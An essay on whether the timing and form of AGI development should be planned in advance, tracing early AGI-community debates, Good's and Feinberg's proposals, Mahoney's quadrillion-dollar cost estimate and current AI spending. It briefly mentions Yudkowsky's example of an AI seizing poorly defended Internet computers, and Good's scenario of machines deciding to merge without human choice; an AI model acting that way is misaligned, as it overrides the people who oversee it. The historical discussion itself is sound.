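# Should the timing and form of AGI development be planned in advance?

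## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the broad range of mental work people do, will take the whole world years of effort to build. Because the effort is so large, people should decide what they want before they build it.

Versions of this argument circulated in the early AGI community, the researchers and enthusiasts who discussed AGI on mailing lists, at workshops and in small projects from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. It sounds like common sense about any large purchase, in the way that a country planning to spend a tenth of its income on a railway would choose the route before buying the rails. But AGI has no owner to make that choice, at least not yet. The "people" who should decide might be the engineers at one company or all of humanity, and a good reason for the engineers to plan may not apply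 to everyone else.

### The terms

Nason (2007) asked the AI researcher Ben Goertzel what the "general" in AGI means, in *Ben Goertzel*, an interview for the website Machines Like Us. Goertzel answered that a narrow AI program solves one specialised kind of problem and a programmer has to change it before it can do anything else, while an AGI can handle kinds of problem that are new to it. He thought the two so different that no collection of narrow programs would ever amount to an AGI. He said the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Danny Hillis held the opposite view, that intelligence is many small things which engineers could build separately and then join. The disagreement matters for planning because, if Minsky and Hillis are right, AGI might come out of many projects whose owners never set out to build it, and it is hard to say at what point anyone should have stopped to choose its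 timing and form.

The timing and mode of AGI development are open to choice. *Timing* is when developers build and release AGI, including any deliberate delay or pause. *Mode* is what kind of AGI they build, who builds it and how.

Planning also comes in two kinds, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating them as one. *Project planning* covers a developer's decisions about its own design, stages, staff and budget. *Collective planning* covers decisions by a society, or by many states, about whether, when and in what form anyone builds AGI. Without collective planning there is *ad hoc development*, in which many actors each choose the next step as they go, with no agreed goal. Development can be ad hoc even if every developer has an excellent plan for its own project.

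Goertzel's own company, Novamente, is a good example. When Nason interviewed him, the company had done about six years of joint design work and had an unpublished 350-page manuscript on the system. The design combined a logic engine that reasons with probabilities, a method that evolves computer programs to fit a specification, and a scheme for choosing which knowledge the system should focus on at a given moment. Goertzel held that each method alone would fail on hard problems, because the number of combinations to search grows exponentially, and the design specified how the three would pass subproblems to one another. Novamente planned to put infant-like agents into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where human visitors, potentially millions of them, would raise the agents. It also planned to drop the assorted consulting work that had supported it since 2001 and sell only virtual agents.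 Goertzel thought that with a concerted effort the world could, by 2020, reach the "Singularity", the point at which smarter-than-human minds advance technology too fast for people to take a meaningful part.

That is detailed project planning, but over the same years no government, treaty or assembly had settled whether anyone should build such a machine, by 2020 or at all. A hundred companies as well prepared as Novamente would not have settled it either. Conversely, states could agree to forbid AGI for twenty years even if no engineer had drawn up a design.

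Goertzel made a similar distinction. He told Nason that his team cared about ethics, but that its first concern was making the AGI. He assigned the broader question of how to make AGI turn out well to the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit where he was also director of research. The institute could study that question but could not settle it for anyone else.

### Good's single machine

The idea that the whole world should be involved in AGI development is older than any of these projects. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good wrote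 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. This advice concerns the mode of development, and a single builder could follow it alone.

Three years later Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched how the explosion might happen. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then probably just take many times more money, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also expected it to be very expensive, since the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, but he thought fast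 electronic parts might lower the cost.

Good then proposed that sooner or later there should be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He thought that if the first two appeared in America and Russia, the machines could still hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government.

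Good was at least half joking, and his proposal lacks detail as a plan. He did not explain why a state that owned such a machine would hand it over, or what the United Nations would do with it. In the case he worked out most fully, the two machines make the decision and no human chooses anything. He also treated the date as something to forecast, and did not suggest that anyone might choose it. But his reasoning is relevant to the argument about cost, because he mentioned an enormous expense and called for world control on the same page without deriving the second from the first. He argued for a single machine because of the danger of conflict, and said of the expense only that it would be cheap at the price.

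In his better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good discussed cost again, but to make a different point. Lord Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had argued on television that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce new human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but argued that for perhaps double the money the builders could have one far more intelligent than any person. This argument treats a high price as a reason to build a more intelligent machine, and does not address whether to ask the world's permission.

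By 1970 Good wanted something more modest than United Nations control. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he repeats the forecast of an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades and suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers. Private citizens could found such an association, but it is unclear what it could have done about someone determined to build the machine.

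### Feinberg's Prometheus Project

Gerald Feinberg had a much fuller idea of how humanity might choose. He was a theoretical physicist at Columbia who correctly predicted a second kind of neutrino and named the tachyon, a hypothetical faster-than-light particle. McCray (2015), in *Physics at the Frozen Fringe*, traces his interest in humanity's goals to a debate about freezing the dead. In November 1966 Feinberg published an article in *Physics Today* on cryonics, the storage of bodies at low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Several readers who wrote in ignored whether this could work and asked whether anyone should do it, given the problems of overpopulation and food. Feinberg replied in March 1967 that the real challenge was for the human race to decide what goals it wished to accomplish.

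Feinberg gave his book-length answer in *The Prometheus Project* (1968, also cited as 1969). *Ahead of Time* (Milburn, 2019), a study of Feinberg and science fiction, quotes his central argument that technology had brought the age of "world-shaking decisions" whose effects nobody could reverse. Nuclear technology and industrial pollution were early cases, and the deliberate redesign of human beings would be a larger one. Feinberg argued for choosing early because putting off a decision until afterwards leaves it to other people, whose judgement the technology has already shaped. If people re-engineered their own biology, their descendants might well have the technical means to change back, but they would have different interests and would probably not want to.

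The fullest contemporary account of how Feinberg's proposal would work is *The need for long-range goals*, a review by the physicist Lewis Branscomb, who had just become head of the US National Bureau of Standards. Branscomb reports that Feinberg defined a long-range goal as a desired state of affairs that would take many generations to bring about. A Prometheus Coordinating Agency would organise the search for such goals. Feinberg hoped that an international convention could start the process within two years, and that perhaps hundreds of millions of people would then weigh long-range scenarios against each other in what Branscomb called a global town meeting. Milburn notes that Feinberg wanted science fiction among the materials, because novelists had often spotted consequences of reaching a goal that its advocates had missed.

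Feinberg did not want scientists and intellectuals, or governments, to make the choices alone, and he still held this view two decades later. He told Shafer (1990), in *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions*, that a government might help carry out the policies but had no place in the larger planning, because humanity had not yet reached general agreement on where it wanted to go. He thought organised religion had to be part of the discussion, as did any group that felt it had a stake. He also described the book's purpose as working out which technologies to foster and which to avoid, so a possible result was not building something at all. He was inclined to go further in his own work. If he discovered how to control ageing, he said, he would probably not publish until he had a better sense of what should be done with the discovery, because nobody can prevent an idea from being used once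 it is out. He did not urge other scientists to do the same.

Feinberg's proposal is almost purely collective planning, and artificial intelligence is one of several technologies it covers. Branscomb liked its aim but thought it would fail, and some of his reasons apply with little change to AGI. He doubted that enough people would join in, and suggested that Feinberg look at how Moral Re-Armament, an international movement for spiritual renewal, had fared in the Soviet Union and China. He rejected Feinberg's assurance that science already understood the natural world well enough to keep ignorance from harming the choice of goals. He also thought Feinberg had paid too little attention to what happens after people vote for a goal. He observed that Americans would readily vote to abolish poverty and had the wealth to do it, yet poverty persisted.

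That last objection seems to me-sized trouble for any scheme of the kind.

Feinberg's process would have produced a decision, but nothing in Branscomb's account of the process would have made a laboratory in Moscow or New Jersey obey it. Any scheme of this kind faces the same serious problem.

Branscomb proposed a rival goal of keeping humanity's options open and preserving variety in the gene pool. Joanna Russ, the science fiction writer, was far harsher in The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1969). She singled out a passage in which Feinberg defended deliberately conditioning future generations. He had argued that every society conditions its children anyway, so doing it consciously, in the service of freely chosen goals, introduced no new moral principle. But the children would not have chosen those goals themselves. Feinberg had seen this difficulty, and Milburn quotes him asking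 whether the living should, or could, bind future people to their own purposes.

The convention never met. Goertzel came across the book in the town library in Haddonfield, New Jersey, in about 1973, when he was about seven. He tells the story in *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, a 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He remembers Feinberg as wanting the United Nations to run the education and the voting, which fits poorly with Branscomb's review and with what Feinberg told Shafer. Goertzel also says that if a rational world government had made safe, beneficial AGI a priority in 1970, the world would have had AGI well before now, a conclusion that Feinberg's cautious side might not have welcomed. Collective planning can speed up a technology as well as hold it back. Goertzel does not expect much of it in practice, since he thinks people mostly deal with things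 at the last minute or after the fact.

### The early AGI community

People with such interests found each other through online mailing lists. The Extropians list, which dates from the early 1990s, brought together enthusiasts for life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. SL4, a later and narrower list, was named after "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale that ranks people by how startling a future they can contemplate calmly. The AGI list covered designs for thinking machines, and the Singularity list covered what might follow if one of those designs worked.

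Goertzel recalls on the podcast that in the early 2000s nobody could hold a session on human-level AI at an ordinary AI conference, and that the subject came up in the bar afterwards, along with reincarnation and backwards time travel. When he and his colleagues put "artificial general intelligence" on the cover of a book of papers, people laughed and told them that AGI meant adjusted gross income. He organised the first AGI conferences later that decade. So the people who argued about how the world should plan for AGI had very little money, no authority and, for a long time, few listeners outside their own circle.

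Their organisations were small. Webmind, which Goertzel co-founded in the late 1990s to build a thinking machine, grew to more than 120 employees, according to Nason. Novamente followed in 2001. When Nason spoke to Goertzel, OpenCog was still a proposal for a set of open-source AGI tools, including versions of Novamente's core algorithms. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

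Three members of this community matter most for the dispute over planning:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, started the SL4 list and argued that builders must get an AI's goals right before it can improve itself.
- Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned entrepreneur, led Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog, and expected to learn a good deal about safe AGI by building early versions of it.
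- Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes data-compression software, put the cost of AGI on the scale of the whole world economy, a premise that neither Good nor Feinberg had needed.

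## How much would AGI cost, and would it take the whole world?

Mahoney estimated that automating all human labour would probably cost $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars), one of three conclusions he drew from about twenty years of research. In 2019 he estimated that the world pays people $87 trillion a year to do work that machines are not smart enough to do. A quadrillion dollars is about eleven and a half years of that pay.

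As an investment the sum is less absurd than it looks. Machines that did all the world's paid work would save $87 trillion in their first year, a return of 8.7%. Mahoney had the world's pay growing at 3 to 4% a year, so the savings would cover the price in about ten years. (This leaves out power, repairs and replacement, which would lengthen the wait.)

He was clear that the money would buy several billion human-level minds, not just one. Dividing a quadrillion dollars by the seven billion people he counted in 2019 gives about $143,000 per mind. The first mind would cost far more than the average one, because whoever builds it has to pay for all the design work. Even so, it might be true both that automating the economy would cost a quadrillion dollars and that one company could afford to build an AGI. Much of the early AGI community's quarrel over cost came from people pricing different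 things.

### Hardware, software and knowledge

Mahoney divided AGI into three components: hardware, software and the knowledge that people carry in their heads.

Mahoney based his hardware estimate on the brain. By his 2019 figures, a brain has 10^14 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), performs 10^25 operations in a lifetime, and uses 10^-15 joules per operation. Over eighty years, that is about 4 × 10^15 operations a second on about four watts. He thought transistors were a million times less efficient, so a transistor machine doing the same work would draw four megawatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity alone would cost $3.5 million a year, to replace a person whose share of the world's pay is about $12,000 a year. Seven billion of these machines would need more than a thousand times all the energy humanity now uses. So the quadrillion dollars cannot be the cost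 of simulating seven billion brains on 2019 chips. But Mahoney expected nanotechnology and biological computing to lower costs further, and he advised anyone who wanted to solve AGI to work out how to compute by moving atoms instead of electrons.

Mahoney's estimate of the energy transistors need was too high. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip released in 2022, does roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes less than a thousandth of the energy he assumed. Four H100s would match his estimate of the brain's computing power and use about $2,500 of electricity a year. The comparison is loose, since one synaptic operation may be worth several arithmetic ones and moving data also takes energy. But it makes the power needed to run a single mind look plausible. Running seven billion minds on such chips would still take about twenty terawatts, roughly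 the world's current energy use.

Mahoney had a second reason to expect the hardware to be expensive. He had tested thousands of versions of 200 compression programs on a gigabyte of text. A program that predicts the next letter well can store a text in fewer bits, so compression measures how well the program predicts language, and Mahoney took this as a measure of intelligence. He found that prediction improved only with the logarithm of computing time and memory, so each equal improvement required multiplying both. His tests went up to 32 gigabytes of memory and a million operations per byte. He put the human level at 10^13 bits of memory and 10^14 operations per character, about forty times more memory and a hundred million times more computation than he had tried. The trend would have to hold far beyond the range he tested, and he said his results did not rule out cheaper routes to AGI.

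Software is a small part of Mahoney's $1 quadrillion estimate. He took human DNA as the program to match, at 6 × 10^9 bits, and equated it with 300 million lines of code. He held that programmers had averaged ten lines a day since 1950, so the work would take 30 million days, or about 120,000 person-years at 250 working days a year. At $130,000 per person-year, the rate Goertzel used in a 2010 budget, the software would cost just under $16 billion, or about one part in 64,000 of the total. This could be far too low, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it and a newborn cannot do anyone's job. But a program a hundred times longer would still cost less than 0.2% of Mahoney's total.

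Workers know a great deal that nobody has written down, and Mahoney pointed out that people can pass it on only at about 150 words a minute. He also cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that a person's long-term memory holds about 10^9 bits. English carries about one bit per letter when compressed by a good model, so speech conveys roughly 900 bits a minute. Conveying 10^9 bits by speech would therefore take over 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. As a rough estimate, this would cost about $115,000 per person at average world pay, or $800 trillion for seven billion people.

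That would be most of the quadrillion, but the sum depends almost entirely on how much people's knowledge overlaps. If others have already supplied 99% of what each person could say, the cost falls to $8 trillion. Interviews are the item that could most easily push the total to the scale of the world economy, but the developers of today's language models have mostly avoided them by training on text that people had already written for other reasons.

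Mahoney did not expect any one organisation to pay for AGI. In 2011, he defended a design in which many specialised programs pass messages to one another. He called writing the common protocol a tiny effort beside the "enormous costs" of supplying the knowledge and the computers. He compared the protocol to the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the standards underlying the Web, which he said one person wrote in six weeks, and the rest of the work to building the Web itself. Under this design, the whole world would pay for AGI as it paid for the Web, without anyone approving the total cost.

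### The forecast of 2008

In April 2008 Mahoney used cost to estimate when AGI would arrive. He wrote that the goal was to do the work people are paid to do, not to copy the brain, so the date depended on when a machine would become cheaper than a worker, who then earned a world average of about $10,000 a year. He guessed that modelling language would take at least 10^12 bits of memory and about 10^13 operations a second, compared with 10^16 operations a second for simulating a whole brain. If computing costs kept halving every eighteen months to two years, AGI was at least ten to fifteen years away, or thirty if there were no shortcuts to simulating the brain. The gap between these estimates is consistent with the thousandfold difference in computation, which would take about ten halvings, or fifteen to twenty years, to close.

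Steve Richfield, another member of the AGI list, disputed many of the inputs. He had heard from laboratory researchers that fewer than one synapse in a hundred has any effect, though those that do seem to compute much more precisely than the one bit each that Mahoney assumed. He also thought that the easy gains from shrinking transistors were over, and that with adequate funding, a better chip architecture could bring AGI to market in a couple of years for about the price of a PC. That September he suggested spending a billion dollars or so, in small pieces, on every approach anyone had, to find the easy advances. He doubted that success would take a trillion. Mahoney replied, "Maybe the problem really is hard." He said that researchers had made the easy advances by the early 1960s, and that Google and Microsoft had billions to spend and strong reasons to spend them.

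Mahoney's ten to fifteen years ended between 2018 and 2023, and his thirty years will end in 2038. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, within the earlier period. It was not AGI by his standard, but it could attempt a wide range of paid office work for a tiny fraction of a wage. Mahoney's forecast did well for one based on a guess about brains and a rule of thumb about chips. Richfield's couple of years ended in 2010 with nothing on the market.

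### A team of ten, or thirty-three

Yudkowsky went from something close to Mahoney's picture to nearly its opposite in a little over two years.

A member of the Extropians list had suggested that a fully automated workforce would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Technology evolves, ergo automation evolves*, replied half mockingly that he could build a transhuman intelligence for the same price. He compared the estimate to a promise to remodel your basement in two weeks, which always means six months, and said he might have believed $400 billion. When Eugene Leitl pressed him for a schedule, Yudkowsky admitted that his own figure was pure intuition, based on how many programmers and how much time he thought the job would take. He expected the program to be the largest and most complex ever written, since it would be the last one the human race needed to write.

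In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the intuition into a plan. He argued that a true mind is too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so building one would take an industry. A small group would start an open-source core, and businesses would adopt it because it made their software cheaper to write and repair. He thought this incentive was strong enough at a time when information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States. The businesses' programmers and computers would then improve the core. He too compared the core to the protocols of the Web, and wanted the rest of the work spread "across the shoulders of a planet".

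Yudkowsky later added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The Singularity Institute now meant to have a private team build a *seed AI*, with the industry as the fallback. A seed AI is a first AI that reaches higher intelligence by repeatedly improving its own design. Yudkowsky believed that he understood seed AI better than before and that it might need fewer resources.

Yudkowsky's predicted date for the Singularity also moved, from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, asked why, and doubted that the technology of 2008 would be enough even if someone networked every computer on the planet. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied the same day. He no longer imagined the whole human race holding a far-off celebration where it networked its computers to build the seed AI, because he said he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf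 network, a cluster of ordinary linked computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that nerve cells work at only about 200 steps a second, so the brain needs huge numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast processor could do one step after another. He compared this to a spreadsheet, which would also need massive parallelism if it had to run on a 200-hertz chip.

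Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where she could find the development plan, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. He said the institute would first get its tax exemption. He would then finish the design in enough detail for engineers to start, and the institute would raise money and hire some highly intelligent engineers.

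In the same message, Yudkowsky mentioned his old estimate for a human-equivalent computer, 10^17 operations a second. His cut lowered that to between 10^13 and 10^14, and Mahoney later guessed 10^13 for language. Their estimates of computing power were close, but they disagreed widely about the total cost because Mahoney thought the machine would then have to learn what billions of people know, while Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to develop further on its own.

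It would be unfair to treat what Yudkowsky wrote about the Beowulf cluster as his current view, because he has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. The argument about serial steps also looks weaker now, since today's leading models run on chips that do thousands of operations at once, and their developers keep buying more of these chips.

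Goertzel never wanted the whole human race to work on AGI. In 2008 he said that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether his OpenCogPrime design was adequate for human-level AGI. He thought that with great care and not too much bad luck, the project might run at full speed on $1.5 million a year and achieve amazing results within three years, and that it did not need funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He acknowledged that he had no proof the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind his dates.

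His 2010 budget was more exact. He wanted ten AI developers, five programmers to make the system run efficiently on many machines, five people for robotics and five for virtual worlds. Support staff and managers brought the total to 33. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or as little as $10 million if more of the staff worked outside the United States. For this he expected an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that its makers could teach, study and build on.

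Goertzel's $25 million was for a single AI at the level of a small child, while Mahoney's $1 quadrillion was for the equivalent of the world's entire adult workforce, so Mahoney's estimate was much lower per mind. Goertzel did not estimate the cost of getting from toddler level to the level of a prize-winning scientist. He said only that it might not take a great deal longer.

Nobody with the money believed in the budget enough to test it properly. Goertzel complained that a possible donor would ask the AI expert at the local university, who would probably reply that human-level AI was centuries off. He wanted a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik did for space flight, but he needed the money to build it. Others on the AGI list had the same trouble. When Mahoney asked one of them when to expect a demo, the answer was "Six months after I somehow obtain 10 megabucks." OpenCog continued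 with smaller sums and did not reach toddler-level ability.

### One project or the whole economy?

These budgets rest on different beliefs about where progress comes from. A small team can pay for AGI if finding one good design is most of the problem, but the team's payroll covers only the last step if progress comes from the accumulated work of a whole economy.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, over many rounds, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most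 industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools help to improve other tools all the time, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in all of human history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools, and then use those to make even better ones. Engelbart's team built a working system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was a good candidate for a small group that could pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson did not think a few more key ideas would have saved it, even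 if Engelbart had travelled in time and seen modern software. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of things that help one competitor pull away from the others, such as cumulative advantage, where early wins make later wins easier. He added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought cumulative advantage and recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the brains using them, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves its own ability to design. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

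Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about speed and power, but who pays for AGI also depends on which of them is right. If Yudkowsky is right, people pay for the seed AI, and it does the rest. It might not even need to buy its hardware, since one of his examples was an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defends them against other AIs. If Hanson is right, the cost is spread over everyone who contributed small improvements to the machine, much as Engelbart's payroll was a small part of what personal computers cost the world.

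Mahoney agreed with Hanson on this. In 2019 he argued that an AI can't improve itself recursively until it has the intelligence of human civilisation, which he put at seven billion times human-level intelligence. By his argument, an AI as clever as one engineer would add only as much as hiring another engineer.

The number is surely too high, because most of the seven billion do not design computers or AI. If the work depends on the few hundred thousand people who do, the threshold is tens of thousands of times lower, and a developer with one AI that is a good engineer can copy it until the chips run out. Hanson would presumably reply that those people depend on suppliers, customers and users, whom a developer cannot copy. This seems right to me only for raw materials and factories, because much of AI research is software.

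To make the dispute easier to settle, Yudkowsky (2013) later proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down its curve of return on investment and say which historical observations would prove the other side's assumptions false. The choice of curve matters a great deal. Suppose that an AI adds computing power at a rate proportional to its own intelligence. If intelligence rises in proportion to computing power, both grow exponentially. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, as Mahoney found for text prediction, computing power grows only slightly faster than linearly and intelligence rises more and more slowly. Both curves leave out software improvements, which give more intelligence for the same computing power and have turned out to matter a lot.

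### What AI costs now

Companies now spend far more than Goertzel or Yudkowsky asked for and far less than Mahoney predicted. In *‘We could hit a wall’*, a Guardian article from January 2026, Milmo reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that spending on data centres will reach $2.9 trillion by 2028. That is about a trillion dollars a year, or a little over 1% of Mahoney's figure for the world's pay, and at that rate it would take a thousand years to spend a quadrillion.

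Single deals are already far larger than the old budgets. Meta borrowed $29 billion for one data centre in Louisiana, more than a thousand times what Goertzel wanted in 2010. It also offered top OpenAI engineers signing bonuses of $100 million, each enough to pay for Goertzel's whole project four times over. Oracle has a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI, not far from the $400 billion that Yudkowsky said he might believe.

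It is hard to say how much of this spending is for AGI, because the same data centres run chatbots and other products for paying customers. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, told Milmo that people can think generative AI is a big thing without believing in AGI, and that the sums are not outrageous compared with the $600 billion a year spent on oil and gas extraction. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, has written that nothing short of AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. If Evans is right, much of the money would be worth spending on ordinary products anyway, so the extra cost of reaching AGI is smaller than the headline figure.

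The money might also be going into the wrong approach. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, compares scaling up current models to building taller ladders to reach the moon. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks progress could stall but probably won't. Measurements so far support Bengio's view. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, mostly in software, has found that the pace of improvement has risen in recent years.

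The first AGI seems likely to be built by a few very rich companies, partly with money raised by selling bonds. The small teams underestimated the cost by a factor of a thousand or more. But a company can try to build AGI without a quadrillion dollars or getting the rest of humanity to join in.

Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky on one point, since no leading company has kept its improvements to itself for long. The Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market in early 2025 at prices roughly 90% below those of the leading Western models. In 2008, Hanson had listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. The leading companies also get their chips, and much of their training text, from the wider economy, so the whole world has contributed to AGI, mostly without being asked.

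Meanwhile the price of any given level of ability has fallen sharply. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) for its model text-davinci-003. By mid-2024 it sold GPT-4o mini, a considerably better model, at $0.15 per million tokens of input, about 130 times less. Chips for AI double their performance per dollar only every two and a half years or so, which accounts for less than a factor of two. Most of the rest must have come from better models and more efficient software, though some may have come from thinner profit margins. In these years software cut the cost of AI much faster than chips did, although Mahoney had expected slow progress partly because Moore's Law does not cover software.

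The newest models are not cheap to run, because they take on longer tasks and think for longer, but Mahoney's concern in 2008 was how the cost compared with that of a human worker. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that frontier models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. It measures this on tasks of a length at which a model succeeds half the time. If an employer can spot every failure for free and gives the failed half to a person, the total cost is 53% of using a person for everything. Checking that takes time would reduce the saving further, but on tasks like these the model already costs less than the worker.

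Automating *all* labour would cost much more, because someone would have to build robots for farms, kitchens and building sites as well as data centres. METR's results come mainly from software engineering, and *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that nobody knows whether the trend extends to physical work.

The thinking part alone would still cost an enormous amount. At Mahoney's $143,000 a mind, the $2.9 trillion that Morgan Stanley expects companies to spend on data centres would pay for about 20 million minds, or 0.3% of his seven billion. If a mind cost a tenth as much, the same money would pay for only about 3%.

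The companies pay for one data centre at a time and need each one to help pay for the next, so nobody has to find the rest of the money in advance. They may never buy the last few billion minds at all, because people will do some jobs cheaply enough and some chips will earn more doing something else.

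## Does a large, long cost mean that AGI should be planned in advance?

Even if AGI did cost $1 quadrillion, nothing would follow about planning without some further premises. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. *Size.* Building AGI will take the whole world many years and a large share of its income.
2. *Unity.* An effort that large is a single undertaking, which people can plan as a whole.
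3. *Lock-in.* Once the effort is well under way, a wrong choice of timing or mode will be very expensive to reverse.
4. *Foresight.* People can find out enough beforehand to choose better than they would by starting and adjusting.
5. *Authority.* Someone can make the choice for humanity and get the builders to follow it.
6. So humanity should choose the timing and mode of AGI before anyone builds it.

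This argument is a reconstruction. Members of the early AGI community stated parts of it, but no known post on the AGI or Singularity lists argues from a worldwide cost to a duty to decide in advance. Mahoney supplied the cost figure but did not draw that conclusion. He wanted a system closer to a market. Under his 2011 message protocol, each computer would rank the others by reputation and would trust an unfamiliar one if a computer it already trusted did. Mahoney remarked that much of the internet already worked this way. Someone in the same thread wrote that the market would determine the winners.

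The blog post *why do we want to build a fully fledged a.g.i.?* comes closest to arguing that a large, long cost means AGI should be planned in advance. It asks readers to think like software architects, who should find out why anyone wants a thing before they design it. It argues that AGI might take many decades and that the payoff is uncertain because nobody can define AGI well enough to recognise it. With expert systems or medical implants, by contrast, people can count the lives saved or the hours gained. The post links a long effort to a decision in advance, but the decision is one an architect makes with a client. Its argument might persuade a client not to go ahead, but it gives no reason why humanity as a whole should make that decision.

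By contrast, one member of the AGI list called in 2007 for an AI effort in the style of the Manhattan Project because he thought AGI was cheap and close. He believed that a robotics lab costing not much more than $50,000 would let enthusiasts compete, and that the Singularity could come as early as 2009. If they did nothing, he expected companies to build AGI first and keep the source code secret.

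People who now want humanity to decide don't usually start from cost either. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) notes that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. But he thinks the decision is due now because AI systems have begun to match and exceed people across many kinds of mental work, and that reason would be just as pressing if the systems cost nothing to build. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies global futures, told the United Nations that an AGI treaty and a system to enforce it might take ten, twenty or more years to set up. Some experts expect AGI within ten to twenty years, so the think tank wants work on the treaty to start as soon as possible. This argument depends on how long the planning takes, so it gets stronger if AGI turns out to be quick and cheap to build, while the argument from cost gets weaker.

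### What size can justify

Companies are already spending enough on AI to make some planning worthwhile. A study that saved 1% of the forecast $2.9 trillion of data-centre spending would save $29 billion. If the study cost $1 billion, a company with a $50 billion budget would not commission it, because that company would save only $500 million. All the companies together would save $28 billion after paying for the study.

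A large total cost spread over many spenders is a reason to fund research jointly. That alone does not justify letting a joint body choose the design, because each company could read the results and decide for itself.

Over a thirty-year project, most of what the planners knew at the start will become outdated, but the builders will also have thirty years to change course. Goertzel recalled in 2019 that when he taught neural networks at university in the 1990s, success with them seemed a long way off. A world assembly choosing a design for AGI in 1995 would have had little reason to pick neural networks, the approach behind today's leading models.

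### Nobody planned London

The Unity premise is the weakest part of the argument. A quadrillion dollars could be a single budget or the total of many separate purchases, and only a single budget has an owner who can plan it.

*World-Wide-Mind publications* describes a scheme for assembling an artificial mind from parts that different researchers put on the internet. It compares the job to building a national economy or the city of London, which humanity built but no individual or company did. Each part of the mind would have someone who understood it, but perhaps nobody would understand all of it. Mahoney also expected AGI to grow as the Web had, with nobody in charge.

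Many different parties paid for the internet, and each considered only its own part. A Pentagon research agency paid for the first links in 1969, and the US National Science Foundation paid for a national backbone in the 1980s. Telephone and cable companies later laid most of the lines, and households bought their own computers.

Some of the early AGI community hoped to work in the same way. In December 2007 Ed Porter and a list member who signed as John discussed whether volunteers could build AGI on home computers linked over the internet. Porter doubted it, because he thought the hard part needed far faster connections. But he liked the suggestion to host OpenCog on Launchpad, a website for open-source software. Projects there can split into branches, and everyone can see which branches people use most. One group could explore complexity while another tested how much AGI would fit on a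 single PC. Launchpad also had a place for people to discuss what they wanted to do, and Porter expected the discussion to improve as working modules came in.

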